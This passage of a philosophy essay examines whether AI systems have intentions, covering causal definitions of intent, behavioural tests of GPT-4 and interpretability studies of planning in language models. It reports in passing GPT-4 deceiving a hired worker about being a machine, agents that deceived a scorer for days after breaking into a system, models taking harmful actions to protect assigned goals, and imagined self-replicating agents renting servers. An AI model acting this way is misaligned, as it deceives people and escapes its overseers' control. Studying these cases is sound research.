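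Now suppose a closed gate blocks the road, and opening it subtracts 1 from the value of the trip. Opening the gate and driving through is worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, while driving up to the gate and leaving it shut is worth −3. But if the gate were certain to be open, driving without stopping to open it would be worth 7, more than the 6 for opening it. So the robot intends the gate to be open, although an open gate is worth nothing to it in itself. Ward and colleagues want this result because someone who intends an end also intends the steps she takes to reach it.

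The simple version fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose the robot carries two parcels worth 5 each, so that driving is still worth 7. If only one parcel were certain to arrive anyway, staying would be worth 5, and the robot would still drive. The simple version therefore implies that it intends neither delivery. We can fix this by treating a set of outcomes as certain, rather than one at a time. If both parcels were certain to arrive, staying would be worth 10 and the robot would stay, so it intends both deliveries. The set must also be as small as possible, or we could add the engine noise to it and conclude that the robot intends that too.

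### The full definition

Ward and colleagues formalize this with a *structural causal influence model*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable depends on another. One variable is the agent's decision, some are matters of chance, and others are *utilities*, numbers that measure how well things go for the agent. Mathematical functions determine every variable except the decision. Background factors supply the randomness, and a *setting* is one complete way those factors could turn out. A *policy* is a rule for making the decision based on what the agent observes.

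Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes some outcomes O in a setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and each variable in Y has its own group of settings. The groups for the variables in O all contain *e*.
2. There is an alternative policy π′ such that E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with each variable in Y fixed, in its group of settings, at the value π would have given it).
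3. No smaller set of variables, and no smaller group of settings, would satisfy condition 2.

Here E(U) is expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the agent's total utility. The alternative π′ must come from a *reference set* of policies that the agent could have followed instead. The diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be, so the definition concerns the agent's reasons rather than what is true.

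Settings matter because an agent may reach its goal by luck. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility whenever the user watches. It shows addictive videos to keep her watching, but sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. The algorithm intends her to watch when its choice of video keeps her watching, but not when she is asleep, since any video would then have had the same result.

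An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gets this case backwards. They also ask what the agent would do if an outcome were fixed, but only to find which *variables* the agent intends to affect. The agent then intends the values of those variables that it likes best among those it thinks possible. If a sleeping user brings the algorithm the highest reward, this definition implies that it intends her to watch only when she is asleep, the one case it cannot influence. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts the definition to several agents who all know the structure of their game.

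Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility. No arrow leads from the engine noise to anything the robot gains or loses, so we can tell from the diagram alone that the robot does not intend the noise.

### Who draws the diagram?

The definition is exact once we have chosen a diagram and a reference set, but different choices can give different answers. We concluded that the robot intends the gate to be open because we compared what it did with driving past without opening the gate. If the only alternative had been staying at home, an open gate would not have made that alternative any better, and we would have classified the open gate as a side effect.

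Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who introduced the reference set, give a case where two choices of reference set both seem reasonable. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if everyone expected him to take another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents, then compared with taking that job, he intends only to impress her. It is tolerable for his intention to vary with the reference set, since how we talk about intentions does depend on what we take for granted.

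The choice of variables is more worrying. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches five others. If the diagram has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. They suggest that the single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The answer then depends on how the agent divides up what happens, and we usually don't know how a neural network does this.

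### Testing machines by their behaviour

We also rarely know a trained network's utilities, or whether it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that does not refer to utilities. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we fix that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximises expected utility however we alter its surroundings and gives up its old policy whenever another is just as good. No real system is that reliable, so in practice the test provides evidence of intent but not proof.

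Their first examples come from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then put a coin directly in front of it. The agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, went for the coin and no longer headed for the end, so by this test it intended to get the coin. The designers had meant both agents to collect coins, and only the change in the game revealed which one intended to.

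Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call an ambulance. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get emergency help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user suggested an apple, and stopped once he mentioned a banana.

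A third test went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that gave instructions for making the explosive C-4, and the model translated it. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was fixed in advance, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that it may have recognised this from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was named.

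I would not treat this as a freak result.

Usually, the only way to make an outcome certain for a language model is to add words to its input. Those words can also change much else, as the mention of explosives may have done here.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the test into sets of multiple-choice questions. For example, a model that has recommended a painkiller for a headache learns that the person has already taken one, and it passes if it switches to another helpful suggestion, such as resting in a quiet room. The largest models of the time scored almost perfectly. The researchers also tested whether models would use harmful means to reach a goal, such as spreading rumours about a boss to get his job. No model consistently chose such means when the goal required them and avoided them when it did not. GPT-4 wrote the questions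 and was also one of the models tested. The smallest models did worst, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning, so a low score may show only that a model did not understand the question.

### What later work measures

More recent studies try to separate what a system aims to do from what it can do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities on tasks that require combining them. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, performed below what their abilities allowed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first checks an agent's abilities and then changes its surroundings. The agent kept to its goal when the changes left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

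Cano Córdoba proposes a measure for investigating accidents, which he and his colleagues introduced in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). Suppose a driverless car has hit a pedestrian. Let P(max) be the probability of a collision if the car had done everything it could to cause one, P(min) the probability if it had done everything to avoid one, and P(car) the probability given how it actually drives. Then:

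intention quotient = (P(car) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The difference between P(max) and P(min) measures how much the car could affect the result. In a simulated crash with a wet road and a parked truck, the quotient was 0.73 but the difference averaged only 0.18, too little to support a conclusion. Cano Córdoba then varied the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 versions of the crash, both numbers passed the thresholds he had set for evidence of intent. This was correct, because he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could.

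However, the quotient cannot by itself separate what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. The parcel robot makes engine noise certain by driving and could have made it impossible by staying put, so its quotient for noise is 1, the same as for delivery. Varying the scenario would help only if some versions gave the robot a quiet way to deliver the parcel.

Two studies from 2026 examine harm more directly. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the reasoning that computer-using agents write down to decide whether a harm was the agent's goal or a mistake made in pursuing a harmless one. This method is quick, but it relies on the agent's own account of its reasons, and Davidson's poisoner could be wrong about his. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses a more careful design. Each scenario threatens the model's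 assigned goal and offers both a harmful response and a harmless one. The identifiers needed for the harmful action appear only in the messages that explain the situation, so the model cannot do the harm without having read why the action is harmful. This removes some of the doubt that undermined the C-4 test. Models sometimes attempted the harmful action early on and then changed course and refused, so a single action can be a poor guide to what a model has settled on.

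Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and averaging the five scores. They call the result "intentionality", though they mean something closer to intention than to aboutness. They have not yet validated the test, and averaging is a mistake if the aim is to detect intent. A system with no stable objective could score 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else. Its average would be 3.2, in the second-highest of their five levels. The score is also meant to guide how closely people should supervise a system, and which outcomes the system intends may not matter much for that.

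### The wild pigs again

The causal theory had trouble with the man whose missed shot stampedes the wild pigs that kill his victim. Ward and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their definition handles the ordinary version well. The man has never thought of pigs and believes that a shot that misses would leave the victim alive, so he does not intentionally cause a death when he misses. Ward and colleagues treat Chisholm's nephew similarly, since he does not realise that the pedestrian is his uncle and so has no reason to run him over.

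The definition works less well if the shooter knows about the pigs. Suppose the death is worth 10 to him, and he thinks the bullet has an 80 per cent chance of killing the victim and a stampede a further 1 per cent chance. Treat each of these as a single setting. If the bullet costs him nothing, shooting is worth 8.1. If the death were guaranteed only in the setting where the bullet would have killed, not shooting would be worth 8, slightly less than shooting. We have to include the stampede setting to reach 8.1, so by the definition he intentionally causes the death when the pigs kill the victim. But if the bullet costs him 3, shooting is worth only 5.1. The bullet setting is then enough on its own, and the definition counts a death by stampede as unintentional. The definition therefore makes his intent depend on the price of the bullet, which surely has no bearing on whether he killed someone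 on purpose.

Davidson's climber, whose hands open because the thought of letting go unnerves him, raises a deeper problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that he had no alternative by the time his hands opened, and they require an intended action to be one of at least two that the agent could have performed. This gives the right verdict, but to apply it we must already know that the nervous climber had no choice and that a man who lets go on purpose did. The same problem arises with a nephew who recognises his uncle in the road and becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car. Hitting his uncle is what he would most like to do, so the definition counts it as intended unless we say that he was not choosing.

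### What the definition takes for granted

The diagram has a place for the agent's decision, and we treat whatever we put there as a decision rather than a twitch. It also includes the agent's beliefs about what causes what, and utilities that represent what the agent wants. With these in place, we can use the definition to identify which outcomes the agent acts in order to bring about, but not to explain what makes something a decision, a belief or a want. Davidson's position in 1963 was roughly the same, though his account did not treat side effects as precisely.

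Like Davidson's early theory, this definition also does little to explain the case of the reviewer who intends to review a book she has not opened. Ward and colleagues argue that choosing a policy commits an agent to its later decisions. But a policy is only a rule for what to do in each situation. Bratman thought intentions were for settling things in advance, and an agent could follow a policy perfectly without ever doing that, by working everything out afresh at every step.

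The behavioural version seems to avoid these assumptions, because it refers only to changes in what a system does. Under this version, a river does not intend to reach the sea, because it would flow there even if its water were certain to arrive by other means. But a thermostat counts as intending to warm the room, because it turns the heating off when the room is warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that this version covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. So to apply it with confidence, we need some other reason to think that the system is an agent with goals.

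This work can still help a defender of the causal reduction claim. If she could explain in causal terms what it is for a system to want an outcome, believe that an action will lead to it, and choose the action on that basis, she would have most of what she needs to distinguish what the system intends from what it only foresees. For a language model, she would have to include in that explanation which of its internal states, if any, play the roles of the beliefs and utilities in the diagram.

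## What has been found inside language models

Researchers can read and alter the internal states of a language model far more freely than those of a human brain, so they can look directly for states that do the work of intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared what they have found with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, drawing heavily on Bratman for the last two. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he explains them roughly as follows:

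- *Directive function*: the state's job is to make the world match it, whereas a belief's job is to match the world.
- *Distality*: the state can concern next summer as well as the next second.
- *Abstraction*: it can leave details open, as an intention to get a well-paid job does.
- *Commitment*: it settles on one option, and the agent does not reopen the question without good reason.
- *Planning*: it prompts a search for means and rules out incompatible plans.

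Williams writes in a summary on PhilPeople that language models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but "differ from human intentions in important ways".

### Opposites and rabbits

Williams looked at two kinds of state. One is the *function vector*, which comes from research on how models pick up a task from examples. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will continue with "down". To find out how, Eric Todd and colleagues identified the *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another, that contributed most to success at tasks like this. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Todd's team then averaged each head's output over many examples and added the averages together to get a function vector. When the team inserted the vector for opposites while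 a model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

*Output features* are internal states that make a particular output more likely. Researchers at Anthropic described them in 2025, in a study of how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model chose the rhyme in advance or only when it reached the end of the line, the researchers built a simplified copy of the network in which far fewer units are active at once, so that each is easier to interpret.

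The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line as well as the end, so that it led up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some features.

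### Reading a state and changing it

Many studies only read a model's states, using a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something from the model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a well-known case in which a language model learned the board game Othello from nothing but lists of moves. Probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

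A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, we can tell which program a washing machine is running from its hum, even though the hum doesn't control the machine. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) add in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that some outputs are predictable without any planning. For example, a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

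To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change that state. They can remove it, strengthen it, or replace it with the corresponding state produced by a different text (*activation patching*). If the model's output changes in the way they would expect from the state's supposed content, the state is one of the causes of the output.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that the two methods can give different answers. They studied the open model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, training probes on 1,000 rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe reading the activations at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than one reading them a word later, even though the later probe was closer to the rhyme. From the probes alone, we might have concluded that all three models choose their rhymes in advance.

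Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the best replacement switched the model to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time, but they used only five pairs of poems, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 78 per cent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the state at the line break also contained information about the rhyme, but replacing it had almost no effect. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line, and changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui altered the state there.

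*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar pattern using another kind of intervention. Altering the state at the last word of the first line worked in every model tested, but altering it at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. An intervention at the last word is weaker evidence of planning because it can work even if the model has not yet chosen a rhyme. If researchers replace the state for "fright" with the one for "day", the model may simply continue as though the line had ended in "day".

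The best evidence that a model picks a rhyme before writing the line comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Gemma models, all of which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### Directive function

Both of Williams's candidates seem to direct what a model does, since inserting them produces the matching behaviour. That is enough to give them the function of directing behaviour if a state's function is just its effect within a larger system. Many philosophers have a stricter idea of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because hearts evolved for the pumping. On this view, to know a state's function we need to know what training selected it for.

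In the first stage of training, a model only predicts text that people have written. Training would keep a state that makes "rabbit" more probable because it helps predict that a writer is about to use the word. Its usefulness for *writing* "rabbit" would be a side effect. Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes, so it can select a state for what that state makes the model do. Williams concludes that some models may have states with a directive function in the strict sense, while others have similar states that only have the same effects.

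How a model acquired its weights probably makes little difference to what we should expect from it. Two models with the same weights would behave in the same way even if one had acquired them by accident. Someone who thinks that whether a state is an intention depends on how it came about may still say that only the trained model has intentions. A causal theorist who focuses on how a state currently controls behaviour doesn't have to agree.

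Williams also suggests that a state may do different jobs at different times. While a model is reading a list of opposites, its state for opposites may only register what sort of list this is. When the model begins to write, the same state may guide what it writes. If so, researchers who want to classify a state as belief-like or intention-like have to know both what it is about and how the model is using it at the time.

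### Distance and abstraction

Williams thinks his candidates do fairly well on abstraction. The state for opposites leaves open which word to produce, and it can also leave open which language to use. Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. When the model was then given a prompt in French or Chinese, it produced a synonym in that language. But the researchers had to apply the new features at six times their normal strength, so the experiment does not show that the features have this effect in ordinary use.

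The evidence for distality is weaker. Friedman and Duede report that Williams's candidates can concern outputs at least ten tokens ahead, which is about the length of a line of verse. The reviewer who intends to read a book next month is thinking much further ahead. An agent might plan further ahead by writing down its plan and rereading it, as a person does with a diary, but neither of Williams's examples tests this.

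### An agent in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigates mazes. The model was given a text map of a maze, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and had to reach a goal square by choosing one move at a time. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones and trained probes on its activations.

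The agent handled means and ends well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts. Keys often mean progress in games, and the researchers suspect the agent learned this association in training.

Probes decoded a rough map of the maze from the activations, with about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correct, and located the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position. Of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. The agent may therefore have been heading for the goal with a faulty idea of where things were. But it had only four possible moves, so a wrong move will often fit a slightly wrong map by chance. The real maze also predicted the agent's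 moves better overall, with about 87 per cent of moves fitting the real maze and 82.5 per cent fitting the decoded map.

Other probes were trained to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Before the agent had written out any reasoning, the best of these probes correctly predicted the next move 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the next five moves 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is easy to beat if paths tend to continue in the same direction. After the agent had reasoned, the probe's accuracy rose to 66 per cent for the next move but fell for sequences of five or more. The activations then seemed to contain more information about the next step and less about the whole route.

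The study did not establish that the agent used any of this information. The researchers tried replacing the agent's internal states with states from mazes in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the tokens they had used for the probes did not change the agent's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the maze or the token just before the move. Replacing everything the agent has computed about the maze is close to showing it a different maze, so the result does not identify which state, if any, holds the goal. The agent's behaviour is better evidence of a goal here than the probe results are.

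### Planning

The rabbit poem contains a simple means-end relation. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming words, and those features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Williams thinks the case for planning is fairly strong, although it rests much more on output features than on function vectors.

Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter test, under which a model plans only if it has a state that represents a later word and causes the model both to write that word and to prepare for it in the words before it. Suppose a model has a state for "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". If removing this state stops the model from writing "Austin", the state meets the first condition. But it probably doesn't meet the second, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

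Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model should continue with "an" if it is about to write "accountant", and with "a" for most other jobs. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases where "an" was correct. It had features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and it did worse when the researchers switched them off. Smaller models that had failed did much better when these features were made five times stronger, but strengthening features chosen at random did not help.

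The feature for "accountant" makes "an" more likely mostly through further steps inside the model. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the feature while holding the model's other features fixed, most of its effect on "an" disappeared. A direct effect could have arisen without any planning, because the two words so often occur together.

The same models planned much less when they wrote verse. The larger ones completed more than half of their couplets with a correct rhyme, and many identified a suitable rhyme early. But unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the largest seldom shaped the line to lead up to that rhyme.

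Planning in this sense is not yet intention. An English speaker who says "an accountant" chooses "an" to fit the coming noun, but she does not separately intend to say "an". She chooses it as part of carrying out her intention to say what someone's job is. A state that controls such details might be closer to a motor intention than to a plan to spend a vacation in Daytona Beach.

Bratman also expected intentions to rule out incompatible plans, and the poems give little sign of this. When Anthropic's researchers inserted "green" into a poem whose first line ended in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but does not rhyme. A poet who intended to rhyme would notice that "green" does not fit and look for another word. The model may have had no intention to rhyme that could rule out "green", or the researchers may have inserted the word so strongly that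 no intention could have overridden it. An experiment that inserted it less strongly might show which explanation is right.

### Commitment

Williams thinks his candidates do worst on commitment. At the end of the first line, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features active for several possible endings, and all of them influenced what it wrote next. If it wrote the second line ten times, it might end with "rabbit" most times and "habit" once or twice, depending on random sampling. The features behave more like competing desires than like an intention, because they make certain endings more likely without settling which one the model will write. Williams suspects that this may be fundamental to how language models work, since they always have many features active at once.

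Drawing on Paul's work on "Plan B" reasoning, Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep their options open. Someone planning a picnic may choose a park near a café in case it rains, so her fallback plan affects how she carries out her main one. They suggest that the model may likewise have committed to ending the line with "rabbit" even though "habit" also influenced what it wrote.

This reply explains how a second option can influence a committed agent, but it does not show that the model was committed to the first. The woman with the picnic goes to the café only if something goes wrong. In the poem, the model can end with "habit" even if nothing goes wrong, because a random draw can select it. To show commitment, researchers would have to find a state that keeps the model heading towards its first ending. They could let it begin a line that leads towards "rabbit", briefly weaken the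 "rabbit" feature, and see whether the model returns to that ending.

A model that reasons before it acts might also commit itself by writing, because it can settle a question in its text, which then constrains everything it does afterwards. In the grid world study, once GPT-OSS-20B had finished its reasoning, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, so random sampling had almost no effect on the move it made. This does not show that the agent was committed to a route, since it chose only one move at a time. But it does suggest that Williams was looking for commitment where there is little of it.

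Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, by the standards of most leading theories of representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect their outputs, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through a process of selection. But beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as serving its goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive, and end with a doubt close to Williams's.

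The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept trying to deceive an imaginary scorer for days, which is more persistence than a game usually requires. This persistence is therefore stronger evidence of a stable disposition, at least while the agents were running. But this evidence, the best available for persistence, comes from their actions and written reasoning. The best evidence of inner causes comes from studies of different systems, which were small or older models doing short tasks.

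### Does inner evidence need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede object more generally to looking for mental states inside a model. They think the evidence is too fragile, because a state that researchers identify in one narrow setting may fit several descriptions. A probe that seems to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true might instead detect whether experts widely believe it. The results for Othello also changed a great deal when researchers looked for "my squares" and "your squares" instead of black and white ones.

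Some mental states differ only in how they behave across situations. A lawyer may *accept* that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says in court just as a belief would, and we could tell the difference only by seeing whether she still relied on it at home or when the evidence changed. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes could tell the two apart. They repeat a point made by critics in neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They argue that researchers should first observe what a model does as they vary its instructions, tools and conversations, and only then look inside for an explanation.

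Goldstein and Levinstein say that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to the models. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

They are right about probes and narrow tests. An observer who had only read the activations of the agent in the maze might never have discovered its preference for keys. But an intervention already tests behaviour, since researchers change a state to see what the model does. Interventions can also reveal differences that don't show in ordinary behaviour. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B can both write rhyming couplets, yet only Gemma's rhyme depended on the state at the line break. To a follower of Dennett, this difference matters only if it leads to different behaviour somewhere else, but to a causal theorist it could determine whether a model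 had settled on a rhyme before it began the line.

Friedman and Duede are also mainly interested in practical questions, such as when to trust a model and how to steer it. They think scientists can answer many of these without deciding whether models have mental states. That may be so, but someone who wants to know whether a model has intentions cannot set that question aside. The most convincing evidence would combine the two approaches. Researchers would find a state in one situation and show that it keeps directing the model towards the same end in situations where the model has to act differently.

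### Can a model mean what it writes?

A well-known argument holds that a language model's words mean nothing, because words have meaning only when someone uses them with the intention of communicating, and models have no such intentions. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) attributes the claim that models lack these intentions to Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and others, who have called models "stochastic parrots". On this view, we can read a model's output as true or false only in the way that the statesman Daniel Webster read the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation shaped like a face, as a message from God. The comparison comes from *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which rejects the argument.

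Several replies accept that models may lack intentions but deny that their words are meaningless. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the designers' intentions are enough, because they built the system to produce true and relevant sentences. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human writing the model learned from. They see more difficulty when a model uses a new name for a new thing, since no earlier writer has used the name that way.

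Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, relies on Ruth Millikan's theory that words have functions of their own. A sentence about the weather fulfils its function when it corresponds to the weather in the right way, and Grindrod thinks that a model's sentences can do this too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that, even if he is right, this does not show that the model produces the correspondence intentionally. That is correct, but it does not refute Grindrod's reply to the original argument. The information on a station's departure board can be true or false even though the board intends nothing, so a lack of intentions would not make a model's words meaningless.

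It might still mean that the model never *asserts* anything. On a traditional view, which Williams describes, to assert something is to say it intending the hearer to come to believe it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* replies that a model's words have a "semantic intent", because its internal states play the roles of concepts. But this shows at most that the states are about something, not that the model uses them to affect a reader.

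An earlier paper by Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), discusses a better candidate. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then sent a deceptive answer. Millière and Buckner grant that the aim depended entirely on the task people had set, but they still think the case challenges the claim that language models cannot form communicative intentions at all.

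The "rabbit" features concern only which word to write, whereas GPT-4's reasoning concerned what another person would believe. For stronger evidence of a communicative intention, researchers would need to find a state inside a model that represents what the reader is meant to believe. They would then need to alter that state and see whether the model tries to get a different point across, and whether it rephrases its message when the reader misunderstands.

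## Whose purposes does an AI system act on?

Suppose researchers found a state inside GPT-4 that made it deceive the freelance worker about being a machine. Someone could accept this and still say that the purpose belonged to the people who gave the model its task. On this view, an AI system may pursue a goal well without having a purpose of its own.

It isn't obvious how much this matters for intention. The man at Anscombe's pump who works only for his wages is carrying out somebody else's purpose when he fills the cistern, but he still fills it intentionally. He also has his own reason for doing what his employer wants, which is that he wants the money. Those who deny that AI systems have their own purposes think that nothing in the system corresponds to wanting the money.

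### Purposes from nature and purposes from people

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, summarises the paper "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own". He says that organisms and AI agents both literally act for purposes, as when a bird looks for food or an AI agent looks for a flaw in some software. Things like rocks and glaciers do not, so a glacier carves a valley without any purpose. But he says that AI agents at present act for purposes that people impose from outside, whereas an organism's purposes are its own.

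Shea says that in nature, purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". His earlier work on biological functions suggests what he means. Suppose a bird hides seeds in autumn and finds them again in winter, even when snow covers the ground or it starts from an unfamiliar tree. It can do this partly because finding seeds has kept it alive. It has also learned from its successes, and natural selection favoured ancestors that did the same. In each case, the behaviour's past results help explain why the bird behaves this way now, so the behaviour can have a purpose without anyone else wanting the bird to find the seeds.

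A corkscrew, by contrast, is for opening bottles because people make it and use it for that, and opening bottles does nothing for the corkscrew. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) makes the same point about a bed, whose purpose does not come from the nature of wood, and argues that serving users or maximising reward likewise does not come from the nature of silicon or algorithms. But a bird's purposes come from how its parts are organised, not from the nature of carbon, so we should compare the bird with the trained network rather than with the silicon.

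Shea thinks an AI system lacks purposes of its own even when it pursues goals its makers did not want. The CoinRun agent that ran past coins to the end of each level shows why someone might think so. Its designers did not want this behavior, but the behavior also did nothing to keep the agent in existence. It was a by-product of training that people ran for their own purposes. Similarly, a satnav that directs drivers into a river has gone wrong by its makers' standards, but it has not acquired a purpose of its own.

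*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) likewise holds that any goal that emerges in reinforcement learning is "ultimately imposed on the system". But nobody chose such a goal, so "imposed" can only mean that it came from a process outside the system, and the same is true of whatever natural selection gave the bird.

Shea allows that non-living things could have purposes of their own. He already sees tiny hints of such purposes in AI systems, and he thinks people could choose to build powerful tools instead of developing those purposes further. Suppose an agent could earn money online, rent its own servers, and make copies of itself with slightly different habits. Copies that earned enough would keep running, and the rest would stop. After many generations, the agents would do whatever had kept agents like them running, whether or not anyone found it useful.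 Their purposes would have much the same source as the bird's.

### Does caring depend on staying alive?

The philosopher Tom Cochrane makes a stronger claim in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He grants that AI agents come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, but says these mean nothing apart from the aims people set. A footballer who runs past a defender is trying to score, but scoring matters only because she is playing football, and without that larger goal she is just moving about. Cochrane thinks living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity develops out of the processes that constantly rebuild their bodies and keep them alive. An AI agent's activity has no such connection with life, so he thinks the agent is unlikely to care about anything independently.

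*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a similar reason. An organism produces its own components, while engineers designed an AI system's computation to be independent of the physical process that runs it. Hunger changes an animal's choices, but a model recommends the same restaurant whether its data centre has plenty of power or is about to lose it.

People care about many things that don't help them stay alive, and a hunger striker will risk death for a cause. Cochrane can reply that only the *capacity* to care has to develop out of staying alive. That is a plausible account of how animals came to care, but it doesn't show that the capacity couldn't develop in another way. Shea's more cautious claim is easier to defend.

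Cochrane also concludes that a system without goals of its own has no mental states at all, because perceiving and thinking are tasks that we perform for some goal. He distinguishes intentionality, or aboutness, from intention, but thinks that the two significantly overlap. They overlap less than his argument requires, since someone can hear a car alarm without trying to hear anything.

Shea and Cochrane both rely on the idea of natural purpose, to which some biologists would object. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, thinks that the idea has no place in the modern science of evolution. Shea needs only the idea, which biologists accept, that the past effects of a bird's behaviour help to explain its present behaviour. But anyone who refuses to call this a purpose cannot use it to distinguish birds from machines.

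### Analysing artificial agency through human goals

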